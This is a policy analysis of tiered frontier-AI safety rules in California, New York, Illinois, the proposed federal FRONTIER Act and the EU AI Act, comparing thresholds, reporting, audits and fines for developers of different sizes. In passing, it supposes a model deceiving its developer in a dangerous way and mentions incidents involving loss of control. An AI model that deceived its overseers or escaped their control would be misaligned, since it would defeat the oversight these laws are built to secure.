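The September 5 amendments raised the threshold to $500 million, dropped the audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and created the lower tier. At the start of July, hypothetical frontier developers with revenues of $50 million, $300 million and $800 million would all have owed the full duties. With the $100 million threshold, the first would have owed nothing and the other two everything. Under the law as enacted, all three owe the basic duties, but only the third owes the rest. Compared with the $100 million threshold, the enacted law adds some duties for the smallest company and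 removes most of them for the middle one.

The September analysis lists the higher threshold among the changes made to address opposition, and doesn't base the figure on an estimate of risk or compliance costs. Three opponents, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations, disliked the result and told the committee that the bill should focus on "model risk, not developer size". They quoted Bommasani and colleagues' warning against customary measures of company size. Both associations have very large technology companies as members, so they had commercial reasons to want smaller rivals covered, but their argument about risk is still sound.

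Anthropic disagreed and praised the bill for exempting smaller companies that are "less likely to develop powerful models", but the compute threshold already excludes most of them.

The legislature's own findings have a similar problem. In one, the legislature says it wants to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", as though smaller companies were always behind. A company with a leading model and $100 million in revenue counts as small and gets the same relief, even though it isn't behind. In the finding that Chilson cites, the legislature accepts that smaller companies' models "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". The statute doesn't make that legislation automatic, although a state department must recommend updates to the definitions every year.

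### New York added a lower tier by amendment

The RAISE Act had no lower tier when New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, so developers below its cost threshold had no duties under it. That version covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing costs to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), a summary by a company that tracks state legislation. *New York’s RAISE Act Is Now Law* (Peltz and Lawrence, 2025) describes the act that the governor signed that December as targeting "only the largest developers".

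That version may still have been harder on small developers than its replacement. If a run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million in chip rental, as estimated earlier, almost every frontier developer would have passed the $100 million threshold and owed the full duties, even with no revenue. The penalties were also far higher. According to California's September committee analysis, which compared the two bills, New York's could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a repeat.

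Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes with legislators before signing the RAISE Act, and she signed the resulting amendment on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment replaced the training-cost threshold with California's revenue threshold and added California's lower tier. A laboratory that spends $140 million on a training run and sells $20 million worth of services moved from the full duties to the basic ones, while one that does the same run for $60 million moved from no duties to the basic ones. Laboratories that can do such a run for $60 million are probably rare today, but cheaper computing could make them common.

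The amended text from the New York State Senate requires the same seven-item transparency report from every frontier developer and has the same ban on misleading statements. It gives developers much less time to report an incident than California does. They have 72 hours from when they determine that one has occurred, or learn enough to reasonably believe it has. If a laboratory found strong evidence on a Monday morning that its model had deceived it in a dangerous way, and needed ten days to understand what happened, it could finish investigating before California's deadline. New York would require a report by Thursday morning, though the laboratory could correct it later. Smaller developers get no extra time, although they have fewer people to investigate.

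New York's act has no whistleblower rules for developers in either tier. Earlier drafts included them, along with outside audits, but MultiState confirms that the final act dropped both. Employees must rely on whatever protection other employment laws give them.

New York requires much the same framework, risk summaries and internal-use reports from large developers as California does. Its wording is a little firmer, since the framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic. Unlike California, New York also requires a developer to get the state's agreement before sending internal-use summaries less often than every three months.

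New York goes further than California by registering large developers. Each must file a statement every two years that names its owners and contacts, and pay a share of the cost of administering the law. An office in the Department of Financial Services publishes a list of those that have filed. There is no such list of smaller frontier developers, so officials may first learn of one when it publishes a transparency report. If it never does, they may not know that a report is missing.

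The penalty section again names only large developers, and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A separate fine of $1,000 a day for failing to register covers "any person", but only large developers have to register, so it probably doesn't apply to anyone else. The law exempts universities in the state when they do academic research.

New York's office may write regulations to carry out the act and consider additional reporting requirements, and the act does not limit either to large developers. The office could, for example, try to require smaller developers to disclose more after an incident. It probably could not require them to do risk assessments, because the legislature reserved those for the upper tier.

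### Illinois adds audits at the top

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) point out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that it is the first state law to require large frontier developers to hire outside auditors. The act widens the gap between the two tiers by adding this substantial duty for large developers while keeping smaller developers' duties close to those in California.

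The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the seven-item transparency report from every frontier developer. Developers must also report incidents to both the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred.

Illinois also copies most of California's whistleblower rules, but not the parts about lawsuits. The act has no special burden of proof and no award of attorney's fees, and it states that it creates no private right to sue. Its penalty section doesn't mention retaliation either. A safety researcher punished by a frontier developer of any size would need to rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act, which the new law leaves intact. Although both states formally protect the same people from the same conduct, a researcher would have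 a much stronger case in California.

Large developers must register from January 1, 2027, and renew every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that certain duties, including the audit, begin only on January 1, 2028. The framework requirement starts on that date too. The framework delay will matter little to a company that also operates in California and New York, where it will already need a framework.

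From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must have experience with technical experts in frontier model safety. The rules on the auditor's financial interests and pay match those in the FRONTIER Act. The developer must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published, but it can require the auditor to read them on its premises and not copy them.

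The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the framework and transparency requirements, explains any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

The audit checks only compliance, so the auditor need not judge whether the framework is any good. Still, it solves a problem that California leaves open, which is that outsiders cannot tell from reading a framework whether the company follows it. California dropped its own audit requirement, which would not have applied to large developers until 2030.

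The audit requirement takes effect 90 days after a company grows past $500 million and first qualifies as large. The framework requirement has no similar grace period. No one audits smaller developers, even to check whether their transparency reports are accurate or whether they have reported their incidents. As in the other two states, penalties apply only to large developers. The limits are the same as New York's, at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

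### Duties by state and tier

Unless Congress overrides them, the three laws will impose these duties once fully in force. "Both" means every frontier developer, and "upper" means only those with more than $500 million in revenue.

| Duty | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
| Basic transparency report | Both | Both | Both |
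| Incident report | Both, within 15 days | Both, within 72 hours | Both, within 72 hours |
| Notice of imminent danger to life | Both, within 24 hours | Both, within 24 hours | Both, within 24 hours |
| No misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Both | Both | Both |
| No retaliation against safety staff | Both; employees can sue under the act | Not in the act | Both; no right to sue under the act |
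| Anonymous internal reporting channel | Upper | Not in the act | Upper |
| Frontier AI framework | Upper | Upper | Upper, from 2028 |
| Risk assessment summaries in transparency reports | Upper | Upper | Upper |
| Summaries of internal-use risk assessments | Upper | Upper | Upper |
| Particular evaluations set by law | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Registration and fees | Neither | Upper, renewed every two years | Upper, renewed every year |
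| Compliance audit | Neither | Neither | Upper, every year from 2028 |
| Maximum civil penalty for breaking the main duties | Upper: $1 million per violation | Upper: $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | Upper: $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |

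## How would the three tiers of the US FRONTIER Act work?

Congress could replace the state tiers with federal ones. The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, is the bill that has come closest to doing so. Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on July 23, 2026. It has three tiers instead of two, and its criteria include what a developer spends on AI as well as what it earns.

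| Tier | Gross revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Any | Any | Transparency report, incident reports |
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Base duties plus framework, yearly compliance audit, registration, summaries of internal-use risks |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Large duties plus an adequacy assessment at least every six months |

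A developer enters the base tier when it starts training a model using more than 10^26 operations. It moves up only if it meets both financial tests for the higher tier.

### How the bill measures size

The bill's revenue threshold is $50 million over three years, or about $17 million a year, compared with $500 million a year in California. Most laboratories with a popular paid product would exceed the federal threshold. The spending threshold of $1 billion over three years, or about $333 million a year, keeps most smaller developers out of the large tier. At the $140 million in chip rental estimated earlier for a training run of 10^26 operations, a laboratory could do seven such runs in three years and stay just below the spending threshold, if it spent almost nothing on salaries or experiments.

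The House bill counts money spent on AI development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security and evaluation, whether accountants treat it as an expense or an investment. It apparently doesn't count the cost of running a finished model for customers. Because evaluation counts, a developer that has spent $995 million on training could reach the large tier by spending $5 million on tests for dangerous capabilities. Few companies would skip tests for that reason, but Congress could easily leave security and evaluation out of the total.

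Affiliates' revenue and spending also count. However, the definition of an affiliate mentions only control "through an intermediary", whereas the usual legal wording also covers direct control. Read literally, the definition might exclude a parent company that owns a laboratory directly. This looks like a drafting mistake, since that exclusion would defeat the purpose of counting affiliates.

Under the bill, the totals are recalculated on the first day of every month, whereas California moves companies between tiers only once a year. Suppose the act has been in force for several years, and a laboratory that already meets the spending test passes $50 million in revenue in mid-March. It becomes a large developer on April 1 and has until June 30 to publish a framework.

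### The base tier

A base-tier developer's transparency report would contain much the same information as the one California requires. The developer would have to publish it in a machine-readable format by the day it deploys the model. It could redact trade secrets or details that could endanger the public, but it would have to explain why and send the full version to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

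A new report is due after a "substantial modification", which the bill defines as a significant change in how a model is deployed that makes a catastrophic risk assessment necessary. The bill lists releasing a model's weights as one example, so a company that sells access to a model and publishes the weights a year later would probably have to submit a second report. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write more exact criteria.

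The bill is less clear about whether base-tier developers must publish risk assessments. The summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office includes them in the report that all frontier developers must make, but Section 4(d) of the bill is narrower. It requires developers to disclose each assessment of catastrophic risk, its results and any other steps taken, but only for work done under "the frontier AI framework at issue". Since only large developers must have a framework, a base-tier developer without one has nothing to disclose under these three items. It probably does have to state how far a third party helped to assess the model, even if the answer is "not at all", because that item doesn't mention a framework.

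A base-tier developer that voluntarily writes a framework may be worse off than one that doesn't. The bill defines a framework as documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks, and the definition isn't limited to large developers. If a small laboratory writes such a protocol, runs tests under it and finds that its model gives novices useful help with a pathogen, it arguably has to publish the assessment and its results, except for details that would endanger the public, while a rival that has run no tests has nothing to publish. Because omissions can lead to fines, a small laboratory would have a reason not to write a protocol, which is the opposite of what the sponsors want. Congress could avoid this by limiting the three items to large developers, or by making every developer disclose any assessments it has done, with or without a framework.

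The ban on false statements is narrower than California's too. It covers only false statements that a developer knowingly makes in its transparency report about subjects the report must include. A base-tier developer that falsely claimed in a blog post that its model was useless to terrorists would not break this provision, though it might break general laws against deception.

Incident reporting requirements would be considerably stronger than in California. A developer would have to report unauthorised access to a model's weights, or a loss of control, even if nobody had been hurt. The deadline would be 72 hours, as in New York and Illinois.

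Developers in the base tier would also face real penalties, unlike those in the lower tier in any of the three states. These penalties make the question of fine-tuning more pressing, because the bill uses California's ambiguous wording. A start-up that spends a few thousand dollars adapting another developer's frontier model might owe up to $1 million a day for failing to file a half-page report. A court would probably not impose a penalty close to that size, but the start-up's lawyers would have to consider the risk.

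### The large tier

A large developer's framework must cover much the same topics as California law requires. The main difference is that the Commerce Department must set minimum requirements within 180 days and review them every year.

Those minimum requirements could matter more than anything in the list of topics. For example, a regulation might require every framework to include tests of biological capabilities by outside experts. That could make evaluation mandatory, though a developer might sue, arguing that Congress never authorised it. An Under Secretary who disliked regulation could instead just restate the list. Either way, the requirements would not apply to the base tier.

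A developer must hire its first compliance auditor by the deadline for publishing its first framework, which is a year after the law takes effect or 90 days after the developer becomes large, whichever is later. The first audit may therefore cover a framework that is only a few weeks old, and the second will probably be more informative. The auditor can also recommend better ways of complying with the framework.

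Registration is stricter than in New York. A large developer that has not filed a current statement of its owners and contacts, or has not paid its fee, may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model. But the penalty is only $10,000 a day. For a company spending $1 billion over three years, a full year of violations would cost about as much as it spends in four days.

Base-tier developers do not register, and the bill does not require them to report their revenue or spending. The Commerce Department would have to rely on press reports, investors' disclosures or developers' own honesty to know when one had crossed $1 billion.

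### The very large tier

Only very large developers must be assessed by an independent verification organisation (IVO). To get a licence, an IVO must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan of the benchmarks and methods it will use. The first assessment is due no earlier than a year after the Commerce Department licenses an IVO with the capacity to take on a client, so the duty never begins if no qualified organisation applies.

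The assessment covers models that the developer uses internally as well as those it sells. When an IVO finds a weakness, it recommends corrective actions, and the developer has 14 days to tell the IVO what it has done or plans to do in response. The IVO then has seven days to give its opinion on whether the response is adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the original assessment, the developer must send the government a report that includes this opinion and publish a redacted copy of the assessment.

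The bill leaves the Commerce Department to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, and does not directly order the developer to carry out the recommendations. A developer could in principle tell its IVO that it intends to do very little, receive a critical opinion, forward that opinion to the federal government and still meet every deadline.

A verification organisation can lose its licence if a model it verified turns out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and the developer failed to act. This gives it some reason to be strict, but it is largely immune from lawsuits over any catastrophe the model causes. Without this immunity, probably few organisations would accept the work, since no small auditing firm could pay for a billion-dollar disaster. But the immunity also means that careful assessments depend mainly on the department's willingness to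 revoke licences.

A very large developer still owes the compliance audit, so it would need two outside organisations unless the same one qualified for both jobs.

### The June draft had two tiers

The three tiers revise an earlier discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and Trahan released on June 4. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft was 269 pages long and covered workforce policy, cybersecurity and research as well as frontier models, and the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours. The sponsors later split the draft into separate bills, and its safety rules moved into the FRONTIER Act.

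According to the June summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the draft would have required every frontier developer to produce transparency and incident reports. Large developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue (the same threshold as California's), would also have needed a framework and a licensed independent verification organization (IVO) to check both their compliance and the framework's adequacy.

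The July bill therefore gives some companies heavier duties than the draft did, and others lighter ones. A frontier developer that earned $60 million and spent $2 billion on AI in the past three years was outside the draft's upper tier, but under the bill it must write a framework and pay for audits. A developer that earns $1 billion and spends $2 billion on AI each year would have needed an adequacy assessment under the draft. Under the bill it needs only a compliance audit, because its three-year totals of $3 billion and $6 billion are below the thresholds for the very large tier.

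The bill also dropped the draft's whistleblower protections, which covered contractors as well as employees and offered double back pay to anyone who suffered retaliation.

Rep. Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor, gives the reason for the new thresholds in the press release that announced the bill, the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). He praises the bill for linking coverage to substantial investment in AI research and development, and for covering only "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models". His description fits the upper two tiers well, but the base tier has no investment test and would cover a start-up that trained a single frontier model.

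The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute preferred the new version. In an endorsement collected by Capitol Releases, it called the bill the strongest federal proposal so far and praised its use of feedback on the draft, but said some areas still needed improvement.

### Anthropic's "or" and the start-up objection

Anthropic's 2026 proposal would cover developers of very large models that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The spending threshold is three times higher than the FRONTIER Act's when both are expressed per year. But a laboratory with no sales could still be covered because of its spending alone.

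Anthropic's rule would cover a company only if it crosses the compute threshold and also earns $500 million or spends $1 billion in a year. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became President Trump's AI adviser in 2025, objected that the proposal's compute threshold would reach start-ups. That would be a strong objection if compute were the only test, since cheaper computing will let smaller companies cross the threshold. But a start-up that earns or spends enough to meet the financial test can surely pay someone to write a safety framework.

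Some young companies raise billions before they have a product, and the rule would cover them. That is not a fault if the tier is meant to spare companies that cannot afford compliance, because these companies can. Sacks's objection is stronger if the tier is meant to help challengers catch up with established laboratories, because the duties take up researchers' time as well as money.

His objection applies better to the FRONTIER Act's base tier, because membership in it depends on compute alone. But the duties in that tier are light, and a start-up that could not manage them would also struggle to run a frontier model safely.

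### Four developers under three rules

Four hypothetical developers show how much the choice of test matters. Each has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. In this simplified comparison, they have no affiliates, all their revenue comes from AI, all their spending counts as AI research, and both revenue and spending are spread evenly over three years. Their models are also large enough to qualify under Anthropic's proposal.

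| Developer | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | FRONTIER Act | SB 53 | Anthropic's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $20 million | $4.5 billion | Base | Lower tier | Covered |
| B | $400 million | $2 billion | Large | Lower tier | Not covered |
| C | Nothing | $12 billion | Base | Lower tier | Covered |
| D | $30 billion | $40 billion | Very large | Upper tier | Covered |

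Developer D is in the top class under every rule. It earns $10 billion a year, and no plausible threshold would miss it.

Developer C spends $4 billion a year, more than the very large tier requires, but it has no revenue, so it fails the second test for both higher tiers and is in the base tier. If it hasn't released its model to anyone, it doesn't have to produce a transparency report, and its only regular duty is to report incidents. It doesn't have to tell the government what risks it sees in using the model internally, although internal use may be its entire business. For this reason, critics object to requiring developers to meet both tests.

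Developer A, with $4.5 billion of spending, is in the same tier. Another $31 million in revenue over the three-year period would make it a large developer.

Developer B spends less than half as much as A and a sixth as much as C, yet it is the only one of the three that must write a framework and hire an auditor under the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic's proposal would instead cover A and C, which meet its spending threshold, but not B, which earns about $133 million and spends about $667 million a year and so meets neither the revenue nor the spending threshold. B's coverage would depend on when it spent the money, however. If it spent $200 million, $500 million and $1.3 billion in successive years, the total would still be $2 billion, but the last year would bring it under Anthropic's rule.

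California's law treats A, B and C alike because each earns far less than $500 million a year. The federal bill is therefore better at covering developers with modest sales, but it does not cover those with almost no sales.

### Which state laws the bill would override

Section 9 of the bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. The word "new" is unclear, since California could argue that obligations in force since January 2026 are not new. But Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois acts as the intended targets.

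States could still pass laws that apply to all businesses, protect minors, regulate how people use AI, or govern what their own agencies buy. California's protection for whistleblowers would probably survive too, because it limits how a company treats its staff and does not clearly fall into any of the three areas. State attorneys general could choose to receive the federal incident reports and to sue developers for the federal penalties.

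For developers A and C, incident reporting would become stricter and fines would apply, but little else would change. Developer B would gain substantial duties. Companies with high revenue and little AI spending would escape duties. A retailer that earns $30 billion a year and spends $200 million on a single frontier model is in California's upper tier today. Under the FRONTIER Act it would be in the base tier, and California could no longer require a framework from it. That would be a loss if the model is dangerous, but a reasonable simplification if the retailer is only experimenting with a weak one.

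The clause also covers more companies than the federal duties that would replace state law. It protects any company that builds or trains an AI model, even one trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. If someone stole the weights of a capable model trained with half that amount, the bill would not require the developer to report the theft, and it would stop states from requiring a report.

The June draft would have overridden a wider set of state laws, those that specifically target the development of AI models, but only for three years. Saxena reports that Trahan's office expected it to override California's law on summaries of training data. The FRONTIER Act would probably leave alone that law, which concerns catastrophic risk only incidentally. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, criticized the three-year version at a panel described in Keith (2026), *Panelists Debate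 Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, saying that "Three years is a lifetime in AI". His complaint applies even more to the FRONTIER Act's clause, which has no expiry date.

On the same panel, Matt Schruers, who heads a trade association for technology companies, argued that inconsistent state rules can be especially expensive for small businesses. This is plausible in general, but the argument is weak for small frontier developers. California, New York and Illinois ask them for the same seven facts about each model, so one document satisfies all three. A small developer that reports every incident within 72 hours also meets every state's ordinary deadline, though it still has to file in each state and check each state's definitions. Large developers would save more from a single standard, because their registration, audit and framework rules differ from state to state.

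### Where the bill stands in December 2026

The FRONTIER Act is still a bill. The House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee on the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Obernolte had hoped for a floor vote in December as part of a larger package, but at the start of that month the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law.

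The two lead sponsors may also be starting to disagree about the bill. On November 19 Trahan published a summary of a revised version. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains that the revision would change the preemption clause so that state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. The revision would also let federal officials order a developer to correct inadequate safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). That would close the gap in the very large tier, where a developer can currently answer an IVO's recommendations with a plan to do very little. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may proceed without him.

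A federal floor would make the tiers harder to follow, because a company could be in the base tier federally and the upper tier in California. The retailer with $30 billion in revenue would probably still have to write a framework for California while meeting the stricter federal deadline for reporting incidents.

Trahan had not released the full text of her revision by the end of November. Any bill that has not passed by the end of the current Congress will expire. When the new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027, Democrats will hold majorities in both chambers and the president will be a Republican. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts that both parties will support rules on frontier models but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

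Rep. Ted Lieu, the incoming chair of the House Democratic caucus, is drafting a bill that would compete with Trahan's. It addresses testing, auditing and disclosure, with a federal floor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu has already introduced a separate bill that would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems. That separate bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year, so it would not cover developer C either.

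## How does the European Union lighten duties for models and for firms?

Developers A, B, C and D would all owe the same main duties in Europe if they sold access to their models there. The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies general-purpose models regardless of what their developers earn or spend. The Act also eases some duties for small firms, but nearly all of this relief concerns particular AI products, such as software that ranks job applicants, so a small firm with a powerful general-purpose model gets very little from it.

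### Two tiers of model

The lower tier covers general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*, a model counts as general-purpose if it can generate language and took more than 10^23 operations to train. The upper tier covers models with systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models or others with equivalent impact. The European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a model belongs in this tier if it took more than 10^25 operations to train, a tenth of the US threshold.

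Article 53 applies to every provider, the Act's term for a developer that puts a model on the EU market. A provider must keep technical documentation ready for regulators and give companies that build on the model the information they need. It must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training data.

Article 55 adds the expensive duties for models with systemic risk. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, the provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attacks on it to find weaknesses. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

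The EU therefore requires evaluation directly, which California does not. But California requires incident reports from every frontier developer, while the EU requires them only in the upper tier. If a developer lost control of a model in the EU's lower tier and someone got hurt, Article 55 would not require a report. (A separate rule might, if the model was part of a high-risk product.)

Article 55 is broadly worded, and most of the detail is in the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show how they comply. The code's deadlines for reporting incidents run from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to ten days for a death and fifteen for harm to health, property or the environment, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS. Under *Article 55*, a developer that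 doesn't sign must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

The code also requires outside evaluators, although the Act lets developers do all their own testing. A signatory can go without them only if its model is similar to one already considered safe enough, or if it can't find suitable experts. Companies objected that the requirement went further than the Act. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who chaired the code's working group on technical risk mitigation, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework".

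Small developers may benefit most from the exception for missing experts, although the drafters didn't write it to help them. A laboratory with 40 staff and no contacts among virologists could truthfully say that it had found no experts, while Google could hardly do so.

### How a model changes tier

Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission if its model crosses the compute threshold or otherwise has "high-impact capabilities", roughly those of the most advanced models. The provider has two weeks from when this happens or from when it learns that it will happen. It will usually know before the model crosses the compute threshold. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, which reproduces the Act's explanation of this rule, notes that developers plan large training runs and allocate the computing power in advance.

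The provider can argue in its notification that its model does not present systemic risk despite the training compute. For example, it might show that the model performs far worse than models the public has used for a year without serious harm. To be convincing, though, it would probably have to test the model for dangerous capabilities, which is part of the evaluation it is trying to avoid. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model stays in the upper tier.

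The Commission can also put a model in the upper tier when the model's training compute is below the threshold, but only if it finds that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models already in that tier. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. An annex to the Act sets out the criteria. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* lists the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and training compute. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) adds the number of users, scalability and access to tools.

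Suppose a ten-person company trains a model with 6 × 10^24 operations, and a million people start using it to run software on their computers. The Commission could designate the model based on its number of users and its access to tools, and the company would then owe every duty in Article 55. Officials in California could not do the same to a small developer without a new law.

The Commission can use this power only if it finds out about the model. A provider below the compute threshold has to notify the Commission only if the model has high-impact capabilities, and without thorough testing the provider may not realise that it does. The Commission could also look for such models itself, but a model with a million users is much easier to notice than an obscure one that is very good at virology. If a provider should have notified the Commission and didn't, the Commission can still designate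 the model once it becomes aware of it, as ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure* confirms.

The compute threshold may soon change as well. The Act requires the European Commission to amend it when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and the Commission says it is "currently under review". CSIS reports that in May 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI tracked three models trained with more than 10^26 operations and around fifteen trained with between 10^25 and 10^26. Developers don't always disclose their training compute, so the true numbers may well be higher. By Epoch AI's count, raising the threshold to 10^26 would remove the presumption of systemic risk from about five in six of the models it now covers.

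### Open-source models

A developer in the lower tier has fewer duties if it releases its model openly. The licence must let anyone use, change and redistribute the model, and the developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. A developer that meets these conditions doesn't have to prepare the technical documentation or the information for companies that build on the model. It must still adopt a copyright policy and summarise its training data.

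The exception for weak models with published weights is reasonable, because outsiders can examine these models directly. But the weights aren't a complete substitute for disclosure by the developer, because they don't show how it trained the model or what problems it found.

The exception for open-source models does not apply to those with systemic risk, so a small firm that gives one away owes the same evaluation as a large company that sells one. This makes sense because a company can fix or withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers, but can't recall weights that people have downloaded.

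### Reliefs for small firms

The Act's reliefs for small firms mostly apply to high-risk AI systems, which are finished products that either perform a safety function in certain regulated goods or are used in sensitive areas such as hiring. Under the EU's general definition, a small or medium-sized enterprise (SME) has fewer than 250 staff and either annual turnover of no more than €50 million or a balance sheet total of no more than €43 million.

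*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, extended several of these reliefs in July 2026 to a new category of small mid-cap enterprises. These firms are too large to count as SMEs but have fewer than 750 staff and either up to €150 million in turnover or a balance sheet of up to €129 million.

| Relief | SMEs | Small mid-caps |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified technical documentation for high-risk systems | Yes | Yes, since the Omnibus |
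| Simplified version of some quality-management rules | Yes; only microenterprises before the Omnibus | No |
| Priority access to national test environments | Yes | No |
| Priority access to an EU-level test environment | Yes | Yes |
| Lower maximum fines for most breaches by AI systems | Yes | Yes, since the Omnibus |
| Lower maximum fines for banned uses of AI | Yes | No |
| Exemption from evaluating a model with systemic risk | No | No |

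The simplified documentation is a shorter form that the Commission must design. The firm still has to cover every element in the full list, and the outside bodies that certify some products have to accept the form. How much work the form saves will depend on its design.

Quality management means the written procedures a company uses to keep its products in line with the law. Every provider of a high-risk system can scale these procedures to its size. SMEs can also follow certain elements in a simplified way. Before the Omnibus, only microenterprises, which have fewer than ten staff, could do so. An SME that has "partner" or "linked" enterprises can't use the simplified option. A start-up in which a large technology company holds 30% would usually have a partner enterprise, so it would not qualify.

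Regulatory sandboxes let a company test an AI system under an authority's supervision before selling it. Each member state must take part in at least one by August 2, 2027. The Omnibus also lets the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models, run a sandbox for products that developers build on their own models. A small developer could test a chatbot there, for example, but would still have to evaluate the underlying model.

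The European Union sets lower maximum fines for smaller firms. For most breaches involving high-risk systems, the maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For SMEs, it is whichever is lower, according to the text reproduced by Mishcon de Reya. An SME with €10 million in turnover can therefore be fined no more than €300,000. The Omnibus extended this rule to small mid-caps, so the maximum for a company with €120 million in turnover fell from €15 million to €3.6 million.

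The maximum fines for providers of general-purpose models are in a different article, which has no such relief. According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine any of these providers up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher. The SME with €10 million in turnover could in theory be fined one and a half times its annual turnover for breaking a rule about its model, 50 times the maximum it would face for most breaches involving a high-risk product. The Commission must consider proportionality, so it would be unlikely to impose a fine that large. But small firms' ability to pay does not easily explain why legislators protected them in one article and not the other.

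The Code of Practice gives small signatories a little more help. Its safety chapter says SMEs and small mid-caps should have simpler ways to comply where appropriate. It mentions exemption from some reporting commitments as an example, but does not exempt these firms from evaluation.

The European Union included mid-caps to smooth the transition for growing firms, which would otherwise face the rules for large companies as soon as they outgrew the SME definition. The Omnibus partly moves that jump in duties from 250 employees to 750 instead of removing it. It also postponed the main rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, but the delay applies to companies of every size.

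### A 40-person company under both laws

Suppose a company with 40 staff and €10 million in turnover trains a general-purpose model with 2 × 10^25 operations and plans to sell access to it in Europe and California. At the chip speed and rental price used earlier, the training run takes about 14 million chip-hours and costs roughly $28 million. With 5,000 chips, it lasts about 116 days, and the model crosses the EU threshold on day 58.

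The company has to notify the Commission before day 58, because once it has committed to the full run, it knows that it will cross the threshold. If it signs the chip contract on the first day, its notice is due two weeks later, more than three months before the model is finished. By the time the model goes on sale, the company needs the documentation, copyright policy and training-data summary, as well as the evaluations, risk assessment and security that Article 55 requires. A company based outside the EU also has to appoint a representative in the EU.

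California's SB 53 requires nothing from this company, because the company used only a fifth of the computing operations that would make it a frontier developer. If its next model took six times as much compute, the company would enter California's lower tier.

| | EU, 2 × 10^25 operations | California, 2 × 10^25 operations | California, 1.2 × 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice to regulators before release | Yes | No | No |
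| Basic information about the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Evaluation for dangerous capabilities | Yes | No | No |
| Incident reports | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine | €15 million | None | None |

Europe would treat the company much the same if it had 40,000 staff. Its size would matter for the details of the code and perhaps for the amount of a fine. Size would matter far more if the company also sold a tool for ranking job applicants, because the simplified forms would then apply to that product.

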